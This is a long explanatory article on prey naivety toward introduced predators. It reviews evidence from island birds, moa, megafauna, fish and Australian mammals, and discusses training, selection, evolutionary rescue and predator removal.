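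The pattern fits several cases. Lord Howe and Big South Cape both lie well south of this zone. Guam lies within it, and the forest birds that remained there in 1945 had probably lived with rats for centuries. The monarch flycatchers of Polynesia are an exception. Many live within the zone, yet they declined or died out where ship rats were present.

The profile notes that nobody had tested Atkinson's explanation, and there are others. Pacific rats reached many tropical islands long before naturalists did, so the most vulnerable birds may already have been gone. Crabs may also compete with rats for food, which would protect birds without any change in the birds' behaviour. *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves*, a global estimate of lost bird species, treats native rodents as likely to reduce extinction risk but does not test their effect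 separately. It finds them on about a third of the archipelagos it covers.

An experiment in Sydney comes closer to a test, though it involved lizards. Smith, Dickman and Banks (2017), in *Using effect size benchmarks to assess when alien impacts are actually alien*, studied garden skinks, whose ancestors had lived with Australia's native rats for a very long time. They trapped introduced black rats on four one-hectare plots for 18 months, which kept the density below 2 rats per hectare, compared with 18 on four untreated plots. They caught about half as many skinks on the untreated plots as on the trapped ones. The effect was 0.92 on a standard scale of predator impact. Earlier experiments had typically found values of 0.40 to 0.91 for native predators and 1.22 to 3.05 for introduced ones.

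The black rats therefore affected the skinks about as much as a native predator would. By contrast, a similar-sized skink in New Zealand, which has no native rats, became 30 times more numerous after people controlled rats. But with only four plots of each kind, the Sydney result narrowly missed statistical significance, and the true effect could have been much larger or smaller. Atkinson's observation is plausible and has some indirect support, but the evidence is still weak.

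### People as the new predator

Lord Howe had lost birds before the rats came. In 1788 the ship's captain Thomas Gilbert caught five or six dozen of its tame pigeons, nearly all he found. He broke the legs of some and left them crying, which drew others to investigate. The pigeon was last recorded in 1853. Sailors killed white swamphens with sticks and, according to Lord Howe Island Museum, may have wiped them out before settlers arrived in 1834. But tameness does not explain every loss to people. Settlers killed the island's parakeets for raiding crops, and the last record of them is from 1869.

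The moa of New Zealand, nine species of flightless birds, are a major example of human hunting on islands. The largest females weighed more than 200 kg, and their only known major predator was a giant eagle that attacked from the air. Polynesians settled New Zealand in about 1280, and radiocarbon dates suggest that the moa were extinct by the mid-fifteenth century. Old cooking sites contain the bones of many moa and pieces of their eggs.

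A small human population was enough to wipe out the moa. In 2014 Richard Holdaway and colleagues estimated that the population was probably still no more than a few thousand when the birds disappeared. Moa took years to mature and laid few eggs, so hunters could have killed them faster than they bred even by taking a small share each year.

The evidence against climate as the cause of the moa's extinction is unusually strong. Moa had survived repeated ice ages, which changed New Zealand far more than anything that happened between 1280 and 1450. They also disappeared from many different habitats at about the same time. Morten Allentoft and colleagues (2014) looked for signs that moa had already been declining, using DNA from 281 birds of four species, most of which had lived in the 4,000 years before the extinction. Genetic diversity had remained stable, which suggests that the populations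 were large until people arrived. 10,000 Birds, a birdwatching blog, quotes researchers who reject a similar explanation based on food supply, because very different species would all have had to run short of food at once. They blame introduced mammals "including people".

None of this shows how much of the loss was due to naivety. Nobody recorded how moa behaved when hunters approached, and the settlers also brought dogs and rats and burned large areas of forest. Wary moa might have lasted longer, but they bred so slowly that they could still have died out.

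### Why large animals survived in Africa

From the 1960s, the American palaeoecologist Paul Martin argued that human hunters had caused similar extinctions across whole continents. Around the end of the last ice age, the Americas lost mammoths, giant ground sloths and many other large mammals. According to a 2006 review by Paul Koch and Anthony Barnosky, North America lost about 70% of its groups of large mammals and South America more than 80%, while Africa lost about 20%.

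Martin's explanation was that African animals had evolved alongside humans and their extinct relatives, and so had time to adapt as these hunters gradually became more dangerous. Animals in the Americas met skilled hunters without that history. This is the prey naivety hypothesis on a much larger scale, with people as the introduced predator.

Africa may also have lost its most vulnerable animals earlier. In 2018 Tyler Faith and colleagues found that the number of very large African plant-eaters had been falling for about 4.6 million years. The decline began long before the first good evidence that human ancestors could hunt such animals. The researchers linked it to the spread of grassland. Africa's large mammals could therefore have been more resilient for reasons unrelated to their experience of people.

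Climate is harder to rule out on the continents than in New Zealand, because many of the American extinctions happened while the climate was changing rapidly. In 2014 Christopher Sandom and colleagues compared losses around the world and found that how long humans and their relatives had lived in an area explained the losses better than climate did. But there are only a few continents to compare, and they differ in many other ways. In 2021 Mathew Stewart and colleagues found that declines in large animals in North America followed changes in temperature but not growth in the human population. However, they estimated human and animal populations from the number of radiocarbon dates in each period, which is an imprecise measure. The extinction of the moa also suggests that a small number of people can wipe out large animals, so the lack of a link with human population growth does not rule out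 hunting as the cause.

The timing of people's arrival in the Americas is another difficulty for Martin's account. Human footprints in New Mexico, dated to between 21,000 and 23,000 years ago, suggest that people and large animals coexisted there for about 10,000 years before many of the extinctions. If so, either the first people hunted little or the animals were harder to wipe out than Martin supposed. On the other hand, ground sloths survived on Caribbean islands until about 5,000 years ago, thousands of years after they vanished from the mainland. They lived through the warming at the end of the ice age and disappeared around the time people reached the islands.

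## How well naivety explains the losses

When birds disappear soon after rats arrive, the timing suggests that the rats killed them, but it does not show that the birds were naive. They may have bred too slowly to replace their losses, lived in only one small place, faced very large numbers of rats, or lost their habitat at the same time. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | Expected pattern of losses |
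|---|---|
| Naivety | Prey with no history of similar predators suffer most, and losses slow as survivors gain experience |
| Slow breeding | Species that raise few young suffer most, however wary they are |
| Small range | Species confined to one place go extinct, while widespread species lose only some populations |
| Dense predators | Losses follow predator numbers, and even wary prey decline where predators are very numerous |
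| Habitat loss | Losses follow clearing and burning, including in places without the predator |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. In the equation for Guam's birds, naivety raises the kill rate per predator, plentiful other food raises the number of predators, and slow breeding lowers the prey's growth rate. Habitat loss shrinks the prey population, so a few bad years can more easily wipe it out. Moseby and colleagues attribute the declines to both naivety and predator density. They suggest that introduced predators can become very numerous because they have left behind the larger predators, competitors and parasites that limited them.

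Introduced predators affect native prey about twice as much as native predators do, according to an estimate cited in *Novel predators emit novel cues* (Carthey, Bucknall and colleagues, 2017). Naivety cannot account for all of that difference if introduced predators are also more numerous. But the estimate may understate the harm that naivety once did, because nobody can run experiments on prey that have died out.

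Naivety is the only explanation that predicts how prey behave, so most tests of it measure how they react to a predator rather than how many die.

### Fresh water, sea and land

Freshwater animals seem to suffer more from introduced predators than animals on land or in the sea do. Cox and Lima (2006) argue in *Naiveté and an aquatic–terrestrial dichotomy in the effects of introduced predators* that this is because naivety is widespread in fresh water. On the continents, animals have repeatedly spread into one another's ranges, so most land prey there have experience of every major type of predator. Cox and Lima think similar mixing may have prevented naivety in most of the sea. But fish can seldom cross from one river system to another, so a lake can be as isolated as an island.

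Lake Victoria in East Africa is the best-known example. Its cichlids, small fish that had evolved into many species, lived for tens of thousands of years without the large fish-eating predators found elsewhere in the region. In the 1950s people introduced the Nile perch from nearby lakes, and 40% of the lake's endemic cichlid species later disappeared within two decades. Sharpe, de Lira and colleagues (2020) note in *Testing the prey naiveté hypothesis* that biologists often blame these losses on the cichlids' naivety, but that this naivety is an assumption. Nutrients washing off the land were also making the water cloudier, which is a problem for fish that choose their mates by colour.

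Sharpe and colleagues tested the idea on a small fish in Panama, *Astyanax ruberrimus*. Peacock bass, large predators from the Amazon, escaped from a fishing pond into the Chagres River in 1967. The small fish then vanished from Lake Gatun and had not returned 45 years later. The researchers caught some of these fish in the Chagres and others in a stream that the bass had never reached. They put groups of three in tanks and added water that had held a peacock bass. Only the fish from the river responded.

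This is what naivety predicts, although the comparison involves only one population of each kind. Only one of the two populations reacted to the scent of a native predator that lived at both sites, so something other than experience of peacock bass may have made one population more responsive.

A history with many predators does not always protect fish. The Paraná River in Brazil has a wide variety of native predators, but another species of peacock bass greatly reduced the number and variety of native fish in the river's reservoirs, according to the conference abstract *Non-native predator Cichla kelberi*. The bass may have hunted in a way that no native predator did, or it may have been too effective for experience to help much.

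Anton, Geraldi and colleagues (2020), in *Global determinants of prey naiveté to exotic predators*, pooled 40 studies from 47 sites worldwide. They found that prey in fresh water and in the sea were naive towards introduced predators overall, but that prey on land were not. The results for fresh water and land support Cox and Lima, but the result for the sea does not. Prey were most naive towards predators that had no native relative in the same genus, which fits the idea of predator archetypes. The land result is weak evidence about remote islands because it also covers continental animals, which Cox and Lima would expect to be wary.

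Naivety also declined with time. Anton and colleagues estimate that prey take about 200 generations on average to start defending themselves against an introduced predator. That is 200 years for an animal with one generation a year, and 1,000 years for one with five-year generations. In northern Guam, the bird species that declined by 90% did so in less than nine years on average. If the estimate is even roughly right, many vulnerable populations would die out long before they lost their naivety. But the estimate comes mostly from comparing different populations at different times after a predator's arrival, and populations that died out quickly could not contribute to it.

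### The case against lasting naivety

Australia has the world's worst record of mammal extinctions, and biologists blame most of them on cats and foxes, which arrived more than 150 years ago. But Banks, Carthey and Bytheway (2018) found in a meta-analysis of 94 responses that Australian mammals recognise foxes. The mammals also reacted to cats, but in four of the seven available studies they took more risks in response. Banks and colleagues conclude that a simple failure to recognise introduced predators does not explain the continuing damage. They think researchers should now find out whether the prey respond in the right way.

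Wallach and colleagues present the strongest challenge to the naivety hypothesis. They pooled 134 experiments from 26 studies of 36 small mammal species, weighing from about 10 grams to 2 kilograms. Each experiment compared the animals' reactions to a predator's scent and a control scent. The predators were medium-sized mammals such as foxes and cats, six introduced and 12 native.

The researchers included only wild, locally born animals that already lived alongside the predator. They reasoned that if naivety causes lasting harm, it should still be detectable in these populations. They tested four predictions:

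- Prey should be warier of native predators than of introduced ones.
- They should be least wary of introduced predators that differ most from the native ones.
- They should be warier of introduced predators that have been there longer.
- They should adjust their wariness to the level of danger only when the predator is native.

Wallach and colleagues said they would count the hypothesis as supported if any one of these held. None did.

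To combine experiments that measured different behaviours, they used a standard effect size called Hedges' *g*:

*g* = (average response to predator scent − average response to control scent) / pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation measures how much individual responses vary within the two groups. The average *g* was 0.6 for both introduced and native predators, each with an uncertainty range of 0.3 to 0.9. If responses follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.6 means that about 73% of animals exposed to a predator's scent are warier than the average animal exposed to the control scent.

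Larger prey were warier than smaller ones, whether the predator was native or introduced. Wallach and colleagues suggest this is because foxes and cats are more likely to hunt the larger animals in this size range. If so, the prey are responding to how dangerous a predator is rather than where it came from. But this is an inference from body weight, because the studies had not recorded how often predators killed each species.

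Small mammals in Israel and Jordan, where foxes are native, forage less on the side of the border where foxes are more common. Wallach and colleagues point out that the same is true along Australia's dingo fence, where foxes are an introduced species.

The finding about time is weaker than the finding that prey were equally wary of native and introduced predators. Wallach and colleagues estimate that *g* rose by 0.003 per generation after the predator arrived, with an uncertainty range from a fall of 0.008 to a rise of 0.014. They report no relationship because the range includes zero. But a rise of 0.003 per generation would add 0.6 over 200 generations, as much as the average response. The data cannot rule out a slow loss of naivety like the one Anton and colleagues describe. The data do show that the surviving prey were already wary on average, although every introduced predator had been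 there for less than 200 years.

### Fox scent on three continents

Wooster, Ramp and colleagues ran the same experiment in deserts in Australia, Israel and North America for *Prey responses to foxes are not determined by nativeness* (2024). Foxes had lived at the Australian sites for just over a century, but had probably lived with the small mammals at the other sites for more than 10,000 years.

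At each site the researchers set out 30 to 40 trays, each with 30 pieces of peanut mixed into two litres of sand. The remaining pieces become harder to find as an animal eats, so a frightened animal should give up sooner and leave more. After two days of baseline measurements, the researchers put fox droppings beside some trays and the droppings of a local plant-eater, such as a cow or a donkey, beside others. Cameras recorded what the animals did.

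Small mammals on all three continents spent more of their time on watch near fox droppings than near herbivore droppings, and the increase was similar whether or not foxes were native. Australian animals also spent less time at the trays with fox scent, while those in Israel and North America spent more.

Fox scent did not affect how many nuts the animals ate in any region. Wooster and colleagues take this as a sign that the Australian animals were not over-reacting to foxes. But fox scent did not reduce feeding even among prey with a very long history of living with foxes, so the number of nuts eaten may have been a poor measure of fear. The cameras showed animals carrying nuts away to eat or store elsewhere, which would hide any reluctance to stay and feed.

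Wooster and colleagues then combined their results with earlier experiments on fox scent, giving 80 experiments on 27 species. Prey responded to both native and introduced foxes, with no statistically significant difference between the two groups. This result does not independently confirm the earlier meta-analysis, because the other experiments came from Wallach and colleagues' data.

### Why survivors may mislead

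Naive species may be missing from these experiments because they have already died out. The extinction filter is the effect by which past losses remove the vulnerable species, so that those left to study are the resistant ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a predator reaches a region with 50 naive species and 50 wary ones, and wipes out 80% of the naive species but only 10% of the wary ones:

| | Before the predator | Lost | Surviving |
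|---|---|---|---|
| Naive species | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Wary species | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Naive species make up 89% of the losses but only 18% of the survivors. A researcher who arrived a century later would find mostly wary animals and might conclude that naivety had done little harm. Survivors within a species can also give this impression if the least wary individuals die first. If the ten remaining naive species learned to avoid the predator, the researcher would find no naive species at all. As Carthey and Banks point out, prey that do not become extinct must learn and adapt.

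Wooster and colleagues accept that this probably happened in Australia, and that species that failed to recognise foxes may have died out soon after foxes arrived. Wallach and colleagues do not dispute that prey are often naive at first contact. They also accept that naivety may have contributed to past extinctions, though they consider this untestable. Their results are therefore evidence against naivety persisting for many generations, but are compatible with it having helped to kill island birds within a few years of first contact.

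The filter can explain away any population of wary survivors, so it is not evidence for naivety either, and relying on it too heavily would make the hypothesis impossible to disprove. Better evidence comes from animals that have not yet met the predator, such as the Panamanian fish from the stream without peacock bass.

Bilbies, burrowing Australian marsupials that are vulnerable to extinction, were the only threatened species in Wallach and colleagues' data, and wild bilbies responded to the scent of cats. Wildlife Australia's *NAIVE BILBIES SNIFF OUT CANINE FOE* reports that bilbies with no lifetime experience of mammalian predators were wary of leaving their burrows when dog droppings were nearby, but came out fully when the droppings were from a cat or a rabbit. Wallach and colleagues' criteria exclude animals without that experience. The contrast suggests that wild bilbies recognise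 cats because they have lived with them, whereas bilbies' wariness of dogs may be a legacy of thousands of years with dingoes.

Some survivors also remain naive. The New Caledonian geckos that Gérard and colleagues tested ignored the scent of cats, even though their populations had lived with cats for more than a century. Wallach and colleagues suggest that prey should be savvy within a few generations, or even a few years, of a predator's arrival. That may be true of many small mammals, but it does not seem true of these lizards.

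### Recognising a predator and escaping it

An animal that avoids fox droppings may still fail to escape a fox. Droppings show only that a predator has been nearby, and avoiding them takes little skill. Escaping an attack depends on noticing the predator in time, choosing the right refuge and reaching it. Every experiment in Wallach and colleagues' analysis used scent, because their search found no suitable experiments with other cues such as sound. The results are therefore evidence mainly against level one naivety, a failure to recognise the danger. They are much weaker evidence about prey that respond in the wrong way or not well enough, as water voles do when they flee into their burrows to escape mink.

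Wooster and colleagues acknowledge that Australian small mammals could still be worse than the foxes' native prey at avoiding a live fox. Wallach and colleagues likewise say they did not test whether introduced predators reduce prey populations more than native ones do.

Recognising a predator does not always protect prey from it. In Panama, fish from the Chagres responded to the scent of peacock bass after several decades of living alongside them, yet the species is more than 20 times scarcer where the bass live than where they do not. Its responses may still be poorly suited to a fast predator that hunts by day, since its main native predator ambushes prey at night. Or the bass may eat too many of the fish for any defence to be enough.

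If prey recognise a predator and still decline, other explanations become more plausible. Wooster and colleagues suggest that habitat loss or the absence of top predators may have caused declines blamed on introduced predators. Losing plant cover leaves small animals with fewer places to hide, and top predators such as dingoes can limit the numbers of smaller ones. In the Guam equation, these changes would raise the kill rate or the number of predators without changing how wary the prey are.

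These alternatives do not mean that foxes are harmless. Wooster and colleagues list several findings that implicate them:

- Three species of potoroo, a small relative of the kangaroo, disappeared about ten years after foxes became established in parts of New South Wales.
- Foxes were the main cause of death among captive bettongs, another small relative of the kangaroo, that people released into the wild.
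- Eleven kinds of mammal became more common in Western Australia after people poisoned foxes there.

The poisoning campaigns are good evidence that foxes were keeping those mammals scarce. They do not show why, because removing foxes should help prey whether they are naive, breed slowly or have lost their cover.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments have found naivety in some species and not in others, even among close relatives. *Lack of behavioral response of a native crayfish* (Guell and Dorn, 2026) found that the crayfish did not react to an introduced swamp eel. *Fear of the new* (Raven, MacNeil and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the opposite for kōura, a crayfish native to New Zealand. A mesh screen separated each crayfish from a native eel, an introduced catfish or an empty compartment. In the dark, crayfish near a catfish were more likely to hide than those near an eel,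 although they came from lakes without catfish. In a 1994 experiment, however, kōura reacted more strongly to the scent of eels than to that of introduced trout.

Raven and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar predator may cause a general fear of anything strange, but their evidence is weak. In the dark, each group had only 10 or 11 crayfish, and neither predator had a statistically significant effect compared with the empty compartment. The catfish group had also been hiding more than the eel group before the researchers introduced any fish. In the light, the groups did not differ significantly, and the scents did not detectably change how much the crayfish ate.

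The most informative new test comes from the Florida Everglades, where Burmese pythons have spread. Medium-sized and large native mammals had declined drastically across much of southern Florida by 2003, and most had become extremely rare in the pythons' core area by 2014, according to *Native mammals lack resilience to invasive generalist predator* (2021). Raccoons were among them, but cotton rat numbers seem to have held steady even though pythons often eat cotton rats.

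In *Navigating new threats* (2025), McKee, Hart and colleagues tested whether cotton rats and raccoons differed in their fear of pythons. They put life-size models of a python, a native rattlesnake and a coyote beside trays of food, with an unfamiliar object as a control. Cotton rats left more food beside all three predator models than beside the control. Raccoons did so only beside the coyote. Rattlesnakes hunt rats, so the rats may have come to fear snakes in general. Adult raccoons have had much less to fear from native snakes, and don't seem to treat a large snake as a danger.

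This supports the idea of predator archetypes and shows that naivety can occur on a continent. It also links behaviour to population losses, which scent experiments seldom do, because the species that ignored the python was the one that collapsed. But the comparison covers only two species, and they differ in other ways. Cotton rats breed several times a year, whereas raccoons usually have one litter, so slower breeding could also explain why raccoons collapsed. Testing a fast-breeding mammal that ignores snakes, or a slow-breeding one that fears them, would help separate the two explanations.

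## How naive prey gain defences, or are rescued

Raccoons that ignore pythons could still be saved in three ways. Individual raccoons could learn to fear large snakes within their lifetimes. Selection could make the population warier over generations, as pythons killed the least wary raccoons. Or people could remove the pythons, or keep some raccoons where pythons cannot reach them, which would not require the raccoons to change.

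### Learning within a lifetime

Wolves and brown bears have returned to parts of Scandinavia and the Yellowstone region after 50 to 130 years. *Recolonizing carnivores and naive prey* (Berger, Swenson and Persson, 2001) describes how moose fared along the edges of these expanding populations. In Scandinavia, bears killed a disproportionate number of adult moose that had no experience of them. Around Yellowstone, moose mothers that had lost young to wolves became hypersensitive to howling. The moose were highly vulnerable at first, but within one generation they changed their behaviour in ways that reduced the danger.

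Joel Berger later played recordings of predators to other large prey. Live Science (2007) reports that elk in Siberia, which live with tigers, wolves and bears, reacted five times faster than elk in a Colorado park that had been without its top predators for about 90 years. The animals largely ignored recordings of howler monkeys, whose calls resemble a wolf's howl, so they were not simply reacting to loud noise. The comparison does not show whether the Siberian elk had learned their fear or inherited it. The moose mothers are better evidence of learning, because their reaction followed the loss of a calf.

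A moose that fears wolves may still be easy for them to kill. Sand, Wikenros and colleagues (2006), in *Cross-continental differences in patterns of predation*, found that wolves hunting moose succeeded more often in Scandinavia than in North America, where moose had continuously lived with wolves and bears. Wolves had occupied some of the Scandinavian territories for up to 21 years, yet the moose there showed no change in behaviour that made the wolves less successful. The researchers suggest that a century of heavy human hunting, with few large carnivores present, had shaped these moose's behaviour.

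In their 2015 proposal for training naive prey, Moseby and colleagues warn that prey can probably regain a lost response to a native predator much more easily than they can develop a new one to an introduced predator. The moose were regaining an old fear, so we can infer little from them about how fast a bird could learn to fear the first snake its species had ever met.

### Why the best predators teach least

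An animal can learn only from an encounter that it survives, or from one that a surviving companion witnesses. Suppose that each encounter kills a naive animal with probability *d*, and that the animal escapes and learns its lesson with probability *e*. In the remaining encounters it escapes but learns nothing. Its chance of learning before it dies is

*e* / (*e* + *d*)

If a clumsy predator kills its prey in 10% of encounters, and the prey survive and learn to avoid it in 30%, three-quarters of them learn before they are killed. If a skilled predator kills in 60% of encounters and prey learn in 20%, only a quarter do. Prey are therefore least likely to learn to avoid the most dangerous predators before being killed.

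Companions can improve these odds, because an attack that kills one animal may teach several others. Moseby and colleagues expect social species to benefit most from this, while solitary ones rely more on selection and on what parents pass to their young. In an American experiment with prairie dogs, juveniles trained alongside an experienced adult survived after release about as well as wild-raised ones, while those trained without one did worse. But witnessing an attack doesn't help an animal that fails to understand it or has nowhere to go, like the white-eyes that stayed on their branch while a snake ate their neighbours.

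Conservationists have tried to teach captive animals to fear predators without any of them being killed. They have frightened the animals with rubber bands, water pistols and stuffed predators on wheels, usually while presenting something that looks, smells or sounds like the real predator. Such training often changes behaviour, but few studies have shown that it helps animals survive. Training with real predators seems to work better. In Saudi Arabia, trainers showed captive-bred houbara bustards either a live, muzzled fox or a model of one. Only the birds that met the live fox survived better after release.

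### Training bilbies

Arid Recovery, a fenced reserve of 123 square kilometres in the South Australian desert, has tried both kinds of training on bilbies. Its *Prey Naivety* describes how researchers frightened some bilbies with a fake cat while exposing them to cat scent. They released them with untrained bilbies, then disturbed their burrows and added cat scent. The trained bilbies moved to new burrows, while the untrained ones tended to return to the same burrow each night.

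The researchers then released trained and untrained bilbies outside the reserve, among feral cats. Only one bilby from each group died in the first six months, so the experiment could not show whether training saved lives. The result suggests that naive bilbies can sometimes survive for months near cats.

A later experiment used live cats. *Reversing the effects of evolutionary prey naiveté through controlled predator exposure* (Ross, Letnic and colleagues, 2019) compared bilbies from a paddock without cats with bilbies that had lived for two years in a paddock with a few cats, never more than about one for every three square kilometres. In a small test pen, the bilbies from the cat paddock moved less and kept to cover more during the first five minutes, but after ten minutes the two groups behaved alike.

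Ross and colleagues then fitted radio transmitters to 21 bilbies from each paddock and moved them to a third area, where cats were more common. In the first week, 43% of the naive bilbies died, compared with 14% of those that had lived with cats. Among the animals whose fate was known, 71% of the naive bilbies and 33% of the others died within 40 days. Every death was consistent with a cat attack, and all 14 carcasses carried cat DNA.

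This is rare evidence that contact with an introduced predator can help prey survive, not just make them look warier. But the samples were small, and the difference in survival only just reached statistical significance. The percentages for the full 40 days also leave out animals whose transmitters fell off. Nobody knows why bilbies from the cat paddock survived better. Individuals may have learned from close calls, or the cats may have eaten the less careful ones over the two years.

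### Selection among bettongs

Learning is easier to separate from selection in burrowing bettongs, because researchers measured their bodies as well as their behaviour. These marsupials weigh about 1.5 kg and live together in burrows. They once lived across much of Australia, but by the late twentieth century they survived only on three islands off the west coast. Every attempt to return them to the mainland outside a predator-proof fence has failed.

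In 2014, researchers at Arid Recovery moved about 350 bettongs into a large paddock and added a handful of cats over the following year. A neighbouring paddock held bettongs but no cats. Arid Recovery reports that after 18 months, the bettongs living with cats fled at a greater distance when approached and were slower to approach feeding stations than those in the neighbouring paddock. The population in the cat paddock had also grown, so it could withstand this level of predation.

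The experiment ran for five years. *Addressing prey naivety in native mammals by accelerating selection for antipredator traits* (Moseby, Van der Weyde and colleagues, 2023) reports that the bettongs living with cats eventually fled from an approaching person at about twice the distance that the others did. The researchers had to measure this distance at night, using a headlamp and following a radio signal to find each animal. They recorded 40 metres for any bettong that stayed out of sight, so the true difference may be larger.

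Learning could explain longer flight distances, but it less easily explains why the bettongs living with cats developed longer hind feet than those living without them. In the first years, before cats became numerous, bettongs with longer feet were more likely to survive in the cat paddock. An increase of one standard deviation in foot length went with a rise in survival of about 16% of the average. This relationship was absent in the paddock without cats, which suggests that the cats were responsible. Longer feet may help a bettong escape, or they may simply belong to bigger animals, which are harder for a cat to kill.

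To test whether the change was inherited, the researchers moved adults from both paddocks into a single pen and measured their young. The eight offspring of mothers from the cat paddock had hind feet about 2.6 mm (roughly 2.5%) longer than those of the 13 offspring of the other mothers. This suggests a genetic change, although a mother's experience can sometimes affect how her young develop. The offspring did not differ in head length, even though bettongs with longer heads had also survived better among the cats.

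The cats then bred, and by late 2017 there were 2.08 per square kilometre, about 11 times as many as in 2015. The bettong population, which had risen above 1,000, crashed. Moseby and colleagues could no longer detect that longer feet helped bettongs survive. Too few bettongs may have survived for the analysis to show it, or there may have been so many cats that being slightly better at escaping made no difference. People removed most of the cats in early 2018.

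There is also no good evidence that the changes protect bettongs elsewhere. When researchers released bettongs from both paddocks into new areas with cats, the ones that had lived with cats survived no better than the others. Bilbies with similar experience did survive better.

### What lasted without the cats

Animals waiting in a pen for release would gain little from a defence that fades as soon as the predator is gone. In 2020 the Arid Recovery team moved 11 bettongs from each background into an eight-hectare pen without cats, and over the following months recorded how the animals fed, called, used their burrows and behaved in traps.

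Some differences lasted. Near cat urine, the bettongs that had lived with cats raised their heads more often while feeding. Five to seven months after the move, their females also gave fewer alarm calls than the other females, perhaps because a loud call can attract a predator. On most measures, however, the groups were alike. They visited feeders equally often and used burrows in the same way, and both were wary of a stuffed rabbit as well as a stuffed cat.

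The team compared the groups on 27 measures, some taken just before the move, so one or two differences could be expected by chance. At least one difference was the opposite of what wariness would predict. In an unfamiliar pen on the day of the move, the bettongs that had lived with cats spent less time under cover. Results for docility in traps also conflict. Early in the project, bettongs living with cats became more docile, which the researchers took as a sign of better hiding, but in the shared pen the other group became more docile. The case for lasting wariness therefore depends on a few measures, of which the reaction to cat urine is the most relevant.

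### Practising on a native predator

Using cats to train a threatened species is dangerous, so some researchers have tried a native predator first. Arid Recovery returned western quolls, cat-sized marsupial carnivores, to part of its reserve. If prey treat quolls and cats as the same predator archetype, or if any predator keeps all their defences in use, living with quolls should help prepare them for cats.

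In *Reintroducing native predators improves antipredator responses in naïve prey* (2024), Stepkovitch, Van der Weyde and colleagues tested this on bettongs and spinifex hopping mice. The bettongs came from islands that had been without quolls for about 7,000 years, while the mice had lost contact with quolls about 200 years earlier. The researchers set out food near a stuffed quoll, cat or rabbit, or near a plastic bucket as a control. In separate tests on the bettongs, they used those animals' scents and droppings.

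Bettongs that lived with quolls spent less of their feeding time with their heads down, but they did not distinguish quolls or cats from harmless animals by sight or smell. The hopping mice that lived with quolls, however, became warier near quoll models, and those that lived with cats became warier only near cat models.

Stepkovitch and colleagues conclude that exposure to quolls made the mice warier in general, but found only weak evidence that it improved their response to cats. General wariness could still help a mouse that meets a cat, although the experiment did not measure survival. The mice did not seem to apply their experience of quolls to cats. This is a problem for the idea of a shared archetype, since the two predators are similar in size and both hunt small mammals at night.

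### Evolutionary rescue as a race

Evolutionary rescue happens when a declining population adapts in time to recover instead of dying out. Gomulkiewicz and Holt (1995), in *When does Evolution by Natural Selection Prevent Extinction?*, analysed it as a race between population decline and adaptation. After a sudden change in the environment, deaths exceed births and the population shrinks. Meanwhile, the survivors pass on the traits that helped them survive, so the population becomes better suited to its new conditions. Rescue is likely if births catch up with deaths before the population falls to some critical size, below which a bad season or a run of bad luck could wipe it out.

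A simplified example shows how hard the race can be to win. If a population starts with *N*₀ animals and is multiplied by λ each year, it reaches the critical size *N*_c after

*t* = ln(*N*₀/*N*_c) / ln(1/λ)

years. Take 10,000 animals that halve in number each year, and a critical size of 100. They fall below it after about 6.6 years. Now suppose that each generation lasts two years and closes 10% of the remaining gap between the prey's current defences and the defences they need. The share of the gap closed after *n* generations is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. The population has time for only 3.3 generations, so it closes about 30% of the gap.

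The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because the decline should slow as the defences improve. Suppose fully defended prey would increase by 20% a year, and the growth rate improves in proportion to the share of the gap closed. The population then takes about nine years to fall below 100, and by then it has closed slightly less than 40% of the gap. It would have to start with about 230,000 animals to avoid falling that low.

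Changing one condition at a time in the original, simpler example gives very different results:

| Condition changed | Years until fewer than 100 remain | Share of the gap closed by then |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 | 30% |
| The population starts with 1,000,000 animals | 13.3 | 50% |
| A generation lasts six months | 6.6 | 75% |
| Predators are scarce, so numbers fall by only 10% a year | 43.7 | 90% |

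A hundred times as many animals only doubles the time available, because the population shrinks by a constant proportion. Large populations are also more likely to include a few animals that already have a useful trait, an advantage not shown in the table. Fast breeders gain more than the table shows as well, because they also replace their losses sooner.

Having fewer predators helps most in this example. The bettongs fit that pattern, since their numbers grew and their feet lengthened while cats were scarce, and the population crashed when cats became common. But fewer deaths also mean weaker selection, so a population under light predation may close less than 10% of the gap in each generation. With no predators, there is no selection for wariness.

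A refuge can remove the deadline for adapting. If 200 animals live where the predator cannot reach them, the population never falls below 100, however long the rest take to adapt. But animals in the refuge face no selection from the predator, and if they interbreed with the others, they may slow the others' adaptation.

The figure of 10% per generation is only an illustration and may be too high. Anton and colleagues estimate that prey take about 200 generations to start defending themselves, which implies a much slower pace. Within five years, or less than two generations, the bettongs living with cats were fleeing at about twice the distance of the others, partly because the others had become easier to approach. Some of the difference was probably due to learning, which can help a population last long enough for selection to work. Island birds with small populations, slow breeding and no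 refuge lack most of the conditions that help prey adapt in time.

In 2015, Moseby and colleagues proposed that managers could help naive prey gain defences by adding a few sterilised, radio-collared predators to a fenced population. Managers would track how many prey died and remove the predators if the losses became too great. They would also keep a second population apart as insurance. Some threatened animals would die, but the researchers think the benefits of recovering the population would outweigh their suffering. Ross and colleagues caution that the method may not suit very small prey or species that have been isolated for a very long time. They suggest exposing only part of a population to predators and then returning the survivors to the rest, so that their genes or habits can spread.

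### Removing the predator

Removing the predator helps prey whether or not they can learn or adapt. It works best on islands, where the sea keeps new predators from walking in. In 2022 Dena Spatz and colleagues counted 1,550 attempts to eradicate introduced vertebrates on 998 islands, and 88% had succeeded. Removal can greatly help even flightless birds, such as Lord Howe's woodhens, which recovered after people removed the rats.

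Eradication is much harder on a continent. Katherine Moseby, who led much of the Arid Recovery work, says in the British Ecological Society's *Know your enemy* that people are unlikely ever to rid Australia of cats and foxes. Poisoning and trapping can keep predator numbers down, but both tend to spare the animals best at avoiding baits and traps, so they may become less effective over time. They also have to continue indefinitely, so the prey depend on long-term funding.

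The usual alternative in Australia is to protect the prey on a predator-free island or behind a fence. The country has 75 island havens and 32 fenced ones for threatened mammals, and conservationists credit them with saving at least five marsupial species from extinction. Arid Recovery's fence is 1.8 metres high with a floppy top, so it is hard for a cat or fox to climb over.

A fence protects naive animals only while it keeps every predator out, because even one can wipe out prey that have no defence against it. In 2008 Arid Recovery moved 66 bettongs into a paddock that held some cats, and the bettongs survived there for three years. Then a single fox got in, and by March 2013 no bettongs were left.

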